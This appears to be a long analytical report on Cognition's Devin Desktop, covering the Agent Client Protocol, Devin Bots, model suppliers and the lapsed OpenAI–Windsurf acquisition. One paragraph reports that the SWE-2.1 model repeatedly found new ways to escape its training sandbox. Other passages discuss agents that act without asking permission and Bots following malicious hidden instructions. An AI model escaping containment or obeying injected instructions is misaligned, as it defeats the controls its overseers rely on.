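| `initialize` | Devin Desktop | The two programs agree on a protocol version and on the features they both support |
| `authenticate` | Devin Desktop | The developer signs in, if the agent requires it |
| `session/new` | Devin Desktop | The agent receives the location of the project folder and returns a session number |
| `session/prompt` | Devin Desktop | The agent receives the developer's description of the bug, perhaps with a file attached |
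| `session/update` | Claude Agent | The developer sees the agent's text, plan and actions as they arrive |
| Permission request | Claude Agent | The developer approves or refuses the command that runs the tests |
| File request | Claude Agent | The editor reads or changes a file for the agent |
| Reply to `session/prompt` | Claude Agent | The turn ends, and the agent gives the reason it stopped |

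An agent normally sends many updates, which the editor doesn't answer. When the agent requests permission, it waits for an answer. These messages are enough for an editor to sort agents by status. An agent with an unanswered permission request is blocked, and one that has replied to the prompt has stopped, so someone can look at its work.

The developer can interrupt the agent at any time with `session/cancel`. In its reference documentation, Zed requires the editor to then answer any open permission request with "cancelled". It also advises editors to keep accepting updates, because the agent may still have a few to send. The developer might therefore see another line or two appear after pressing stop.

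An important weakness of permission requests is that the editor can show only the ones the agent sends. An agent running on the laptop may also be able to change files without going through the editor. ACP gives the developer a consistent way to supervise agents that ask first, but restraining one that doesn't requires a sandbox or similar limits outside the protocol.

In version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, the agent replies to a prompt only when its turn is over. In version 2, which is still a draft, it replies as soon as it has accepted the prompt, then reports its progress in updates. That makes more sense for jobs that last hours. The draft also drops file requests from the basic exchange. According to the protocol's *Communication Model*, the only basic request an editor must be able to answer is the one for permission.

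ACP now has wide support. JetBrains, Google and GitHub had adopted it by the time Devin Desktop launched. Kandev, an open-source program for managing coding agents, lists more than a dozen that work through ACP, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Qwen and Devin. Some companies have built ACP into their agents. According to the Agent Client Protocol registry, Claude Agent instead works through a wrapper, a small extra program that translates between the agent and the protocol. When Anthropic adds a feature to its agent, people who use the wrapper may have to wait until someone updates the wrapper too.

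Cognition also uses ACP to run its own agent in other companies' editors. Zed's *Devin* explains how to install Cognition's command-line agent in any editor that supports the protocol. A developer who dislikes Devin Desktop can use Devin in Zed or a JetBrains editor.

ACP is easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. Schmid's *Agent Client Protocol Overview* describes ACP as similar to MCP, but for communication between an agent and the program its user sees. In the discount example, Claude Agent would use MCP to read the customer's complaint in the shop's ticket system, and ACP to tell Devin Desktop what it had found and ask permission to run the tests.

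When a session opens, the editor can use the Agent Client Protocol to tell a new agent which tools are available. In the sample messages in HexDocs' *Agent Client Protocol Overview*, the `session/new` message has a field for a list of MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. On September 24 Cognition fixed a fault that had stopped its own agent from using some of the MCP servers editors passed to it.

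### What an independent review found

JDN published its review of Devin Desktop on June 30, four weeks after the launch. Benjamin Polge, who had tested Devin in April, asked whether Devin Desktop could replace Claude Code or Codex. He found its coding ability fairly close to that of the best agents, and thought the main difference was how developers direct it. They can start several jobs at once and step in only when one needs a decision. JDN called the promise of autonomy attractive but noted the serious competition.

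Polge also thought that Devin Desktop was almost more a universal manager of coding agents than a true IDE, whereas Cognition had described it as a full IDE with an agent manager built in. Both descriptions fit, but Polge's is probably closer to what a new user notices, because the program has a complete editor but doesn't open on it.

This is one reviewer's judgment of a version that still had Cascade and the original board, so it can't establish how well the current program works. The Answer.AI tests of January 2025 are even less useful because they came long before the board. The launch post quotes engineers at five companies who praise Devin Desktop, but Cognition chose the quotations, and the engineers from Modal and NVIDIA were helping Cognition develop the feature they praised.

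None of this shows how much time the board saves. A study could test this by giving developers a set of similar tasks, letting them use the board for half and ordinary agent panels for the rest, and counting the changes that colleagues accept per hour of the developer's attention. Counting the agents running at once would not be enough, since a developer can start ten agents and throw away most of their work.

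### Who benefits from an agent board

As Wu and Wang argued, engineers who manage agents still need an editor for final corrections. If the discount fix is right except for one line, the developer can open the file and change that line. Since October, developers have been able to do the same with cloud agents. A button in each cloud session opens an editor window on that session's remote machine, where the developer can correct the migration.

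Solo developers may gain little from this. If they work with one agent at a time, their board has only one card, and they can see what the agent is doing in a panel beside the code. They can run more agents, but they have to answer all the questions and read all the results themselves.

A board becomes useful when one person runs more agents than they can keep track of from memory. If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can keep four agents busy, dealing with one while the other three work. If each agent needs 30 minutes of attention, the person can keep up with only two, and most people can remember what two agents are doing. To keep 24 agents busy at 10 minutes of attention each, each agent would have to work alone for almost four hours.

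So the number of agents a person can manage depends on how long each agent runs between interruptions, which was part of Cognition's argument for cloud agents in April. The board could be useful to a solo developer with several long, separate jobs. The objection holds for a developer whose work consists of small fixes that need careful checking, but it is a mild one, since the board comes with the editor at no extra charge and one keyboard shortcut hides it.

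Developers who do want a board can also get one from Kandev, which offers a Kanban board outside any editor and can run Devin and other agents. Anthropic's desktop app for Claude Code handles both local and cloud sessions. Cognition's advantage is that it combines a full editor, its own cloud agent and other makers' agents in one program. Ramp, a financial software company, wanted Devin Desktop for this reason. One of its engineers said in the launch post that it would bring the agents they already used into one workspace.

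### Devin Bots and the work they leave

On November 17 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which do much of the coordinating that the board was designed to help people do. A user gives a Bot a goal, and the Bot divides up the work and runs several Devin sessions in parallel, each on its own cloud machine. Cognition says the Bot keeps each session going until the pull request is ready to merge. In an example from Shao's *Fortune* report on the launch, a Bot assigns Devin agents the parts of building an Android version of an iPhone app, then keeps the Android version up to date as the iPhone version changes.

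Devin could already coordinate other agents in March. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a feature in which one session split up a large task, monitored the others, resolved conflicts between their changes and combined the results. Bots are meant to last beyond a single task. Each has its own identity, permissions and memory, which goes back weeks. People can reach a Bot through Slack, text message or phone. Cognition offers templates for jobs such as code reviewer and on-call engineer, and later added one that orders food through DoorDash.

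An agent that works unsupervised for weeks has more time to do damage, and Cognition has restricted Bots in several ways. They run on cloud machines, away from the passwords on engineers' laptops. Administrators choose which code and tools a Bot can use, and each Bot can have its own budget. Network controls are supposed to stop a Bot from sending data out even if it follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads. Since the launch, Cognition has also let companies require a person's approval before a Bot saves an automation, a task that Devin later runs by itself.

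There is little evidence yet of how well Bots work. Cognition told Shao that use among dozens of early customers grew tenfold in two weeks, but growth from an unstated starting point in a product's first weeks is weak evidence that it works well. The share of Bots' pull requests that customers merge and the cost of each pull request would be more informative.

If Bots work, they will take over the jobs the board was most useful for. The shop's developer could give the entire migration to a Bot, which would split the 300 files among several Devins, deal with most of the problems those agents had, and send a Slack message when it needed a decision. The developer would not need to keep track of the agents.

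That would leave three kinds of work for Devin Desktop. One is work that has to happen on the developer's own machine, such as changing code they haven't shared yet. Another is work given to other makers' agents, because Cognition describes Bots as running Devin sessions and doesn't mention them managing Claude Agent or Codex. The last is checking and correcting what the agents produce. Wu told Shao that engineers will need more ways to direct AI and inspect its results as models improve. The editor is more useful than a list of agents for inspecting code, and someone still has to open the migration's pull request, find out why the basket total is now a cent too low, and fix it.

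## Relying on model makers that are also competitors

Devin Desktop hosts Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex alongside Cognition's own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI also supply many of the models that Cognition's agents run on, so Cognition is a customer of two of its main competitors. It presents its independence from them as an advantage. In its May funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Cognition called itself "The Independent Agent Lab" and argued that independence becomes more valuable as customers use more tokens and look harder at what each task costs.

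### Three kinds of neutrality

A coding tool can be neutral in three ways. It can offer several makers' models, such as Claude and Gemini. It can host several makers' agents, which are whole programs such as Codex. And it can be free of ownership by any model maker. A tool can be neutral in one way but not the others. OpenAI could have bought Windsurf and kept offering Google's models in it, and an independent editor could run on a single model.

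| Period | Models from several makers | Built-in support for other makers' agents | No model maker as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf before May 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Windsurf while OpenAI was trying to buy it | Yes, but with much less Claude from June | No | Yes, until a sale went through |
| Windsurf after Google's deal, July 11 to 14, 2025 | Yes, still short of Claude | No | Yes, since Google took no shares |
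| Windsurf under Cognition | Yes, with Claude restored | No | Mostly |
| Devin Desktop, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Cognition can fairly be called mostly neutral, but not entirely. It trains its own models, though it starts from other companies' models, and it favors its own agent, Devin, among those it hosts.

The table also shows how ownership can affect which models a product offers. In June 2025, no model maker owned Windsurf, and it wanted to keep selling Claude. But Anthropic cut most of its supply because it expected a rival to own Windsurf soon.

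### Anthropic's cut of June 2025

Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf did not get direct access to Anthropic's Claude 4 on launch day, while Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin apparently did.

Then, in early June, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its public response, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which is now on Devin's site under Cognition's name. Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that run Anthropic's models, but not enough for all its users.

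People on the free plan or a trial lost direct access to these models. They could still use them by entering their own key, which meant opening an Anthropic account and paying for each use. Subscribers kept the Claude 3 models, though Windsurf warned of short-term capacity problems. Everyone needed their own key for Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute and cut its price by a quarter.

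Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reasons at a TechCrunch event that week. The main one was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was also short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners, and that Kaplan gave Cursor as an example.

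Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep Claude among its recommended models. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, called the move striking because Windsurf was still independent, as far as was publicly known. That point is stronger in hindsight because the sale to OpenAI never happened.

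The Decoder suggested another motive, that Anthropic may have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the fact that Anthropic still let developers run Claude inside Windsurf with a personal key.

Access returned soon after Cognition bought the company, about six weeks after the restriction began. In the July 14 video announcing the purchase, Jeff Wang said that Windsurf and Anthropic were friends again. Two days later, every paying user had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, while free users still needed a key.

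OpenAI's agreement lapsed only days before Cognition's purchase, so it's hard to tell which event influenced Anthropic more. Either way, ownership seems to have mattered more than computing power, because a chip shortage is unlikely to have ended in the same week that Windsurf changed hands.

In its June statement, Windsurf argued that the "magic" of its product was never limited to the model, and listed features that made it special. Three of those features, Workflows, Memories and Deploys, were dropped along with Cascade in 2026. Claude, which Windsurf had played down, was back within two days of the sale. Cognition's choices suggest that customers would miss a leading model more than most editor features.

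### Why an independent tool might not last

The episode is the best-known evidence for a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An independent coding tool buys its main input, the use of language models, from its competitors.
2. Those competitors can raise their prices or stop selling.
3. They sell coding tools themselves, so they gain customers when the independent tool becomes worse or more expensive.
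4. Therefore an independent tool cannot last.

Sacra, a firm that analyzes private companies, makes a weaker version of the argument in its profile *Cognition*. It lists dependence on other companies' models as a risk because a price rise or a limit on access could hurt both Devin and the profit on each sale.

The first premise is mostly true of Cognition, although its own models now do part of the work. The third is plainly true. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex. Cognition's announcement of its latest model also lists Google's Antigravity CLI, Grok Build and Muse Code.

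There is also good evidence for the second premise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information, based on managers at three software firms, that Anthropic ends a customer's discount when the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer then has to negotiate again or pay more. Parekh adds that in April Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate subscriptions. That gives Anthropic's own tool an advantage that Cognition can't easily match. According to Cognition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became more expensive in Devin Desktop on November 21. A million input tokens now cost $5 instead of $4, and a million output tokens cost $30 instead of $20.

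Model makers can also stop supplying their models, and Windsurf is not the only company affected. iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor* reports that OpenAI made a similar decision after SpaceX, which also owns the model maker xAI, bought Cursor. Kaplan had cited Cursor as a lasting partner.

But both cuts followed a sale, or a reported sale, to another model maker. Anthropic supplied Windsurf even while it competed with Claude Code, then cut its supply when OpenAI emerged as the buyer. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that suppliers tolerate a competitor as a customer more readily than a company owned by another model maker. If so, Cognition's independence helps protect its access to models.

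Model makers have an obvious reason to tolerate Cognition, which buys a lot of tokens. Anthropic even advertises the relationship. On July 10, 2026, two days after Cognition launched a model to compete with Claude, Anthropic published *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story about Cognition's use of Claude Fable 5. It features the team that trains Cognition's models.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion also requires that a supplier be irreplaceable or that several suppliers act at the same time. Cognition has three replies: it has other suppliers, it has its own models, and its customers want more than one agent.

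### Other suppliers

The table lists models that Cognition offered in late 2026, and which of their makers' agents can run in Devin Desktop.

| Maker | Models on offer | Maker's agent in Devin Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and the Opus and Sonnet families | Claude Agent |
| OpenAI | GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen; Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI, if the customer connects it through ACP |
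| Cognition | SWE-2.1, SWE-2, SWE-2 Flash, SWE-1.7, SWE-1.6 | Devin Local and Devin in the cloud |
| Makers of open models | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models | Any that supports ACP |

The open-source agent OpenCode works too. The models a customer sees depend on their plan and on what their administrator allows. Cognition offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only in its security product, and only to approved customers.

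Cognition says it typically adds new models from the big makers within minutes of their launch. It recommends that most people use Fusion, which pairs an expensive lead model with a cheaper assistant. Fusion makes Cognition less dependent on any one supplier, because the expensive model does only part of each job.

Cognition had to rely on its backup models in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Anthropic cut off access. Cognition removed Fable 5 from its products on June 12 and restored it on July 1, according to its *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026). Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 during those 19 days.

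This was an easier test than the one Windsurf faced, because the order was not aimed at Cognition and Anthropic still supplied the next-best Claude model. If Anthropic withdrew every Claude model from Cognition but kept selling Claude Code, some developers would surely switch to Claude Code.

### Cognition's own models

The second response is the SWE family of models, which Windsurf began before Cognition bought it. Cognition takes another developer's model and improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This costs far less than building a large model from scratch.

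Cognition also created FrontierCode, the benchmark it uses most. Maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The table compares each recent model with a Claude model that Cognition tested on the same version of the benchmark.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Starting model | FrontierCode score | Claude model for comparison |
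|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | July 8 | Kimi K2.7 | 42.3% (version 1.1) | Opus 4.8: 46.5% |
| SWE-2 | September 10 | Kimi K3 | 50.0% (version 1.1) | Fable 5.1: 50.9% |
| SWE-2 Flash | November 4 | Inkling-Small | 24.0% (version 2.0) | Haiku 5.5: 27.7% |
| SWE-2.1 | November 24 | Kimi K3 | 41.3% (version 2.0) | Opus 5.5: 47.3% |

The gains over the starting models are large. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Kimi K2.7's score from 30.1% to 42.3%, almost level with GPT-5.5's 43.0%. The resulting model, SWE-1.7, also came within three points of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and slightly beat it on a set of issues in several programming languages.

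For SWE-2, Cognition built the cost of the work into training. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the reward for each attempt was

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Cognition used a different λ for each level of effort a user can select. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar. A success that costs $2 earns 0.8, a success that costs $5 earns 0.5, and a failure that costs $2 earns −0.2. The model therefore learns to succeed without wandering. At medium effort, SWE-2 made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, against 48 for SWE-1.7, and its runs cost 81% less on average. Cognition also put it at 64% cheaper than Fable 5.1 for nearly the same score.

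SWE-2 came within one point of Fable 5.1 only on the easier tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading, and SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, while Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder dropped about as steeply as SWE-2, so the fall is not a sign that Cognition had trained its model to suit its own benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, which is not Cognition's test, SWE-2 had scored 27.3% at launch, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

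SWE-2.1 started well behind Claude but closed much of the gap. In the main comparison in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on all five coding benchmarks, including by 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 21 on ProgramBench. It would be a usable fallback if Cognition lost access to Claude, though a weaker model.

The price is the better argument for it. SWE-2.1's list price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Cognition. Take a job that uses 2 million new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens:

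- Fable 5.2: 2 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $20
- SWE-2.1: 2 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $5

A long job also makes the model reread a lot of cached text, which costs $0.20 per million tokens with either model. Ten million cached tokens would add $2 to each bill, making them $22 and $7. The comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and complete the job.

Most customers have yet to pay list price. SWE-2.1 is free until December 8 on plans that people buy online, then costs a quarter of the list price until the end of January. SWE-2 follows a similar pattern, with its list price of $3 and $15 starting in January. SWE-2 Flash stopped being free on December 4 and costs $0.10 and $0.50.

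Cognition still needs other companies to build its starting models. Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Inkling-Small, the basis of SWE-2 Flash, comes from the American company Thinking Machines. This is safer than depending on Claude, bought by the token, because Kimi's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, and Moonshot can't take back a copy once Cognition has it. But if Moonshot stopped publishing new weights, Cognition would have to build on aging models or pay to train its own from scratch.

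Training its own models has also brought Cognition some of the security problems that model makers face. SWE-2.1 is much better than SWE-2 at finding and exploiting security flaws. During training, Cognition tested whether the model could escape its sandbox, with an alarm set to go off if it did. The model found new ways out four times, even after Cognition had searched the sandbox for weaknesses. Cognition says its researchers responded immediately each time.

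### Customers who want more than one agent

Cognition's third reply is that companies won't settle on one model maker's tools. Wu and Wang argued that teams want different agents for different parts of their work and one place to manage them. Cognition also writes in its documentation that engineers on the same project often use different models, each convinced that theirs is best, and it suggests trying at least one SWE, one GPT and one Claude Opus model.

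This is plausible, and it would give customers a reason to keep Devin Desktop that Anthropic and OpenAI would find awkward to copy, since they would have to promote each other's agents. But it does less for Cognition's income, because a customer who runs Claude Agent in Devin Desktop pays Anthropic for the usage. If Claude Agent does all the work, the customer may wonder why they are also paying for Devin.

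Cognition would much rather customers used its own models, and many do. In May it announced that SWE-1.6 had become the most used model in Windsurf, though it didn't say whether it was counting users, messages or tokens. The model's low price and high speed probably helped.

### Margins

The argument against independent tools is therefore more convincing about profit than about survival. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as models and servers, would show how serious the problem is. Cognition, a private company, has not reported its gross margin, and Sacra estimates its revenue but not its margin.

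Cognition sells extra usage at the model makers' own rates, so it can profit from reselling Claude this way only if Anthropic gives it a discount. With a hypothetical 20% discount, Cognition would pay Anthropic $80 for $100 of Claude usage and keep $20. If Anthropic ended the discount, Cognition would keep nothing and would still have to pay for its own servers and staff.

At list prices, the same number of tokens from SWE-2.1 would bring in $25. If running the model cost Cognition $10, again an invented figure, it would keep $15. That is less than it made on Claude with the discount, but the margin would be 60% instead of 20%, and Anthropic could not take it away by changing a contract. Cognition can't earn that margin from most individual subscribers yet, because they use SWE-2.1 for free until December 8.

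## OpenAI's $3 billion agreement and why it lapsed

In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, which would have been OpenAI's largest acquisition up to then. Windsurf bought its models from competitors, and selling itself to one of them seemed to solve that problem, but the deal fell through two months later.

### Agreed, but not sold

Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral carried on May 6, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the deal had not yet closed. A deal closes when the buyer pays and takes ownership. Until then, the company being bought still belongs to its shareholders, and how firmly it is committed to the sale depends on what it has signed.

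According to TelecomLive's *Why and how Microsoft may have 'killed' OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition*, OpenAI and Windsurf had a signed letter of intent, as well as waterfall agreements, which set out how much of the price each group of shareholders gets and in what order. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Varun Mohan posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site. No announcement came the next day, and Lee (2025), in *Why Google dismembered a promising AI coding startup*, could find no formal announcement by either company at any point.

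OpenAI and Windsurf probably had only a letter of intent, not a definitive agreement. OpenAI said Windsurf was free, and the end of an exclusivity period would not have released Windsurf from a definitive agreement.

### What exclusivity allowed

Buyers ask for an exclusivity period because they spend heavily on lawyers and on inspecting the company, and don't want a rival to use their offer as a starting bid. OpenAI and Windsurf have not published their terms. The table shows what an exclusivity clause usually allows.

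| | During the period | After it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Can run its business and bargain with OpenAI, but can't seek or discuss other offers | Can negotiate with anyone, including OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Can inspect the company, ask for a lower price, look at other companies or walk away | Can still buy Windsurf, but may have to outbid others |

The restriction falls mainly on the seller, so sellers want the period to be short. The wait hurt Windsurf because it lost most of its direct supply of Claude over the prospect of the sale.

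The two sides could have extended the period by agreement. They evidently did not, or did not extend it for long enough.

### Which steps a company confirmed

Before turning to Windsurf, OpenAI approached Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, but Anysphere did not want to sell, according to a TechCrunch report that Garfinkle cites. OpenAI spoke to more than 20 companies in its search for an acquisition, according to reports cited in ITPro's *OpenAI is closing in on its biggest acquisition to date*.

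Investors had valued Windsurf at $1.25 billion in 2024, and in February 2025 TechCrunch reported that it was in talks to raise money at a $2.85 billion valuation. By May the valuation under discussion was $3 billion, and the possible investors included Kleiner Perkins and General Catalyst, according to Bloomberg.

| 2025 | Step | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Windsurf discusses funding at a $2.85 billion valuation | TechCrunch, as cited by Garfinkle |
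| April | OpenAI and Windsurf discuss a sale | Press reports, as cited by ITPro |
| Early May | They agree on about $3 billion | Bloomberg's unnamed sources; both companies declined to comment |
| June 16 | OpenAI and Microsoft are at odds over Windsurf's technology | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |
| July 11 | The exclusivity period has expired | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| July 11 | Google is hiring the founders | Google and the founders |

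OpenAI had never announced the agreement, but it confirmed to *Fortune* that the agreement had expired, without giving a reason.

### Microsoft's rights to the code

The best-known explanation involves Microsoft, which had by then invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had broad rights to its technology. Microsoft (2025) said in January that these rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models and infrastructure, for use in products like Copilot. The contract ran through 2030.

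The 2023 agreement covered technology that OpenAI acquired, unless OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated an exception, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). Microsoft's description did not mention companies that OpenAI might buy. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, Microsoft could therefore have used Windsurf's code to improve GitHub Copilot, a competing product. Microsoft had already written some of that code, because Windsurf's editor was a copy of Visual Studio Code, but it would have gained everything Windsurf had added, including the Cascade agent.

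In June the Wall Street Journal reported a standoff between OpenAI and Microsoft over Windsurf's intellectual property, which OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have, according to a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Axios reported that OpenAI was prepared to argue that, because Microsoft already owned GitHub, both companies might avoid trouble with regulators if Microsoft stayed away from a competitor's code. OpenAI's executives had also discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, according to the Journal's sources.

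Accounts differ on who objected to sharing the code. The Journal named OpenAI, but Siegler wrote in *An OpenAI Acquisition Turns Into a Google 'Hackqusition'* that Windsurf was insisting on the separation. According to the most detailed account, Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*, Windsurf's executives raised the problem and OpenAI asked Microsoft for an exception, as it had when it bought io, designer Jony Ive's hardware startup. Microsoft had agreed to the io exception because it had no plans to make consumer AI devices, but it refused the one for Windsurf.

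As Siegler points out, OpenAI didn't need Microsoft's permission to buy a company, so Thurrott goes too far in writing that Microsoft "refused to authorize the transaction". Microsoft reportedly refused to give up its rights to the code, but OpenAI could have bought Windsurf anyway and let Microsoft use the technology.

So the explanation works only if OpenAI or Windsurf preferred no sale to a sale on those terms. OpenAI had an obvious reason to, since it would have paid $3 billion for technology that a competitor could then use without buying anything. Windsurf's reason is harder to see, and Siegler was puzzled that it would care so much when its owners were about to be paid. The founders may have expected to keep running the product and not wanted to compete with their own code. Or part of the price may have been in OpenAI shares, as Siegler guessed, in which case anything that hurt OpenAI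 would also have hurt Windsurf's owners.

Microsoft had two reasons to withhold an exception for Windsurf. Windsurf competed with its GitHub Copilot, and the exception was something Microsoft could trade in its negotiations with OpenAI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business, and the two were still arguing over how large a stake Microsoft would get.

This explanation has better support than the others, mainly because reporters described the dispute almost four weeks before the sale collapsed, when there was not yet a failure to explain. The evidence still comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI and Microsoft answered the Journal's questions about its report with a joint statement in which they praised their "long-term, productive partnership" and said talks were continuing. In the part Axios quotes, they neither confirmed nor denied the dispute over Windsurf.

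Later public statements haven't settled why the deal lapsed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, but the testimony GeekWire reported was about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, not Windsurf. Press accounts from July 2025 blamed Microsoft only in part. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* says the deal unraveled "partly" over Microsoft's access, and ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* cites reports that tension with Microsoft was one cause.

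### Second thoughts about the price

Siegler raised the possibility that OpenAI had also come to want Windsurf less, noting that Cursor seemed to have most of the momentum in the market and that Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. Thrive Capital, an important investor in OpenAI, had also invested in Cursor.

The $3 billion price was high relative to Windsurf's sales. It was about 37 times the $82 million in annualized sales that Cognition reported when it bought the company in July, according to SiliconANGLE. But it was only 1% of the $300 billion at which investors had just valued OpenAI, and a third of Cursor's $9 billion valuation.

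Claude's absence would have mattered less to OpenAI than to most buyers, because OpenAI could put its own models in the editor. But OpenAI might still have worried about losing customers who had come for Claude.

There is little direct evidence that OpenAI had second thoughts about the purchase. Siegler was speculating when he suggested it, and the reports from June suggest otherwise, since OpenAI had no need to fight Microsoft, its largest investor, over the terms if it wanted to drop the deal. OpenAI could have pressed the issue partly to gain ground in its wider negotiations with Microsoft, but that explanation is more complicated and no evidence supports it.

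Windsurf's owners may also have had doubts about the sale. OpenAI's $3 billion was only about 5% more than the valuation in the February funding talks, and no more than the one under discussion by May. This comparison slightly understates the appeal of OpenAI's offer, because a funding round mostly puts new money into the company, whereas a sale pays the existing owners. But Cursor's valuation kept rising, and Siegler wondered whether that had made Windsurf more willing to give up the sale.

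### A smaller offer that was more certain

Google's deal was worth about $2.4 billion, according to the unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). As a headline figure, that is 20% less than OpenAI's offer. It could still have been the better choice if Windsurf's owners doubted that OpenAI would ever pay. Ignoring other differences, the two offers have equal expected value when OpenAI's has an 80% chance of going through:

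0.8 × $3 billion = $2.4 billion

After two months of delay and a public dispute with Microsoft, the owners could reasonably have put the chance of the OpenAI deal closing below 80%. This calculation is only a rough guide. Google's payment included several years of pay for the people it hired, which lowers the amount left for shareholders. But the shareholders also kept the company and found a buyer for it within three days.

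The order of events suggests that Google took advantage of the collapse and did not cause it. Bloomberg's sources said Google's deal came after OpenAI's had failed, and the dispute with Microsoft was weeks old by then. Google's offer better explains why Windsurf did not go back to OpenAI once it was free. Meta had also talked to Windsurf, according to Siegler, so OpenAI would have faced at least two rich competitors if it had tried again.

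It isn't clear how quickly Google acted. OpenAI confirmed on July 11 that the exclusivity period had expired, but *Fortune* did not report the day it ended, so Google may have had hours to negotiate, or much longer.

### Whether Windsurf declined or the offer ran out

SiliconANGLE wrote that Windsurf "declined the offer" and signed with Google instead. *Fortune* wrote that the period ran out and Google then stepped in, which leaves open who was responsible for the deal's collapse.

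*Fortune*'s version is better supported, because an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the expiry, while SiliconANGLE did not give a source for the refusal. But OpenAI had an interest in how people saw the event, since an expiry is less embarrassing for a buyer to confirm than a refusal.

Both accounts may be true, because the end of exclusivity does not by itself cancel an offer. OpenAI could still have been willing to pay $3 billion on July 11, and Windsurf could have declined by choosing Google. Windsurf could also have refused to extend the exclusivity period, which would have meant declining OpenAI's offer before it had another. The known facts don't show which happened.

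### Whether the October 2025 agreement would have helped

OpenAI and Microsoft settled their larger dispute on October 28, 2025, three and a half months after OpenAI lost Windsurf to Google and Cognition. Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring and ended up with a stake of roughly 27% in the company.

The new agreement probably would not have kept Windsurf's code from Microsoft. According to OpenAI (2025), it extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, except for consumer hardware. That exception would cover devices like the ones io was working on, but not a code editor. OpenAI's announcement contains no exception for companies it acquires. The full contract isn't public, so it could include one, but Nadella's comments the following month make that unlikely. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella replied "That's it" when asked whether consumer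 hardware was the only OpenAI intellectual property that Microsoft lacked.

The agreement ends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research earlier. Research here means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, and the rights to it end in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence. Some of Windsurf's methods for training models might have counted as research. The editor was a product that customers already used, so Microsoft would most likely have had rights to it until 2032.

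Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's license is now nonexclusive, according to Microsoft (2026), so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft keeps its access through 2032. If OpenAI bought a coding startup today, it would probably still need a special exception to keep the startup's code away from GitHub.

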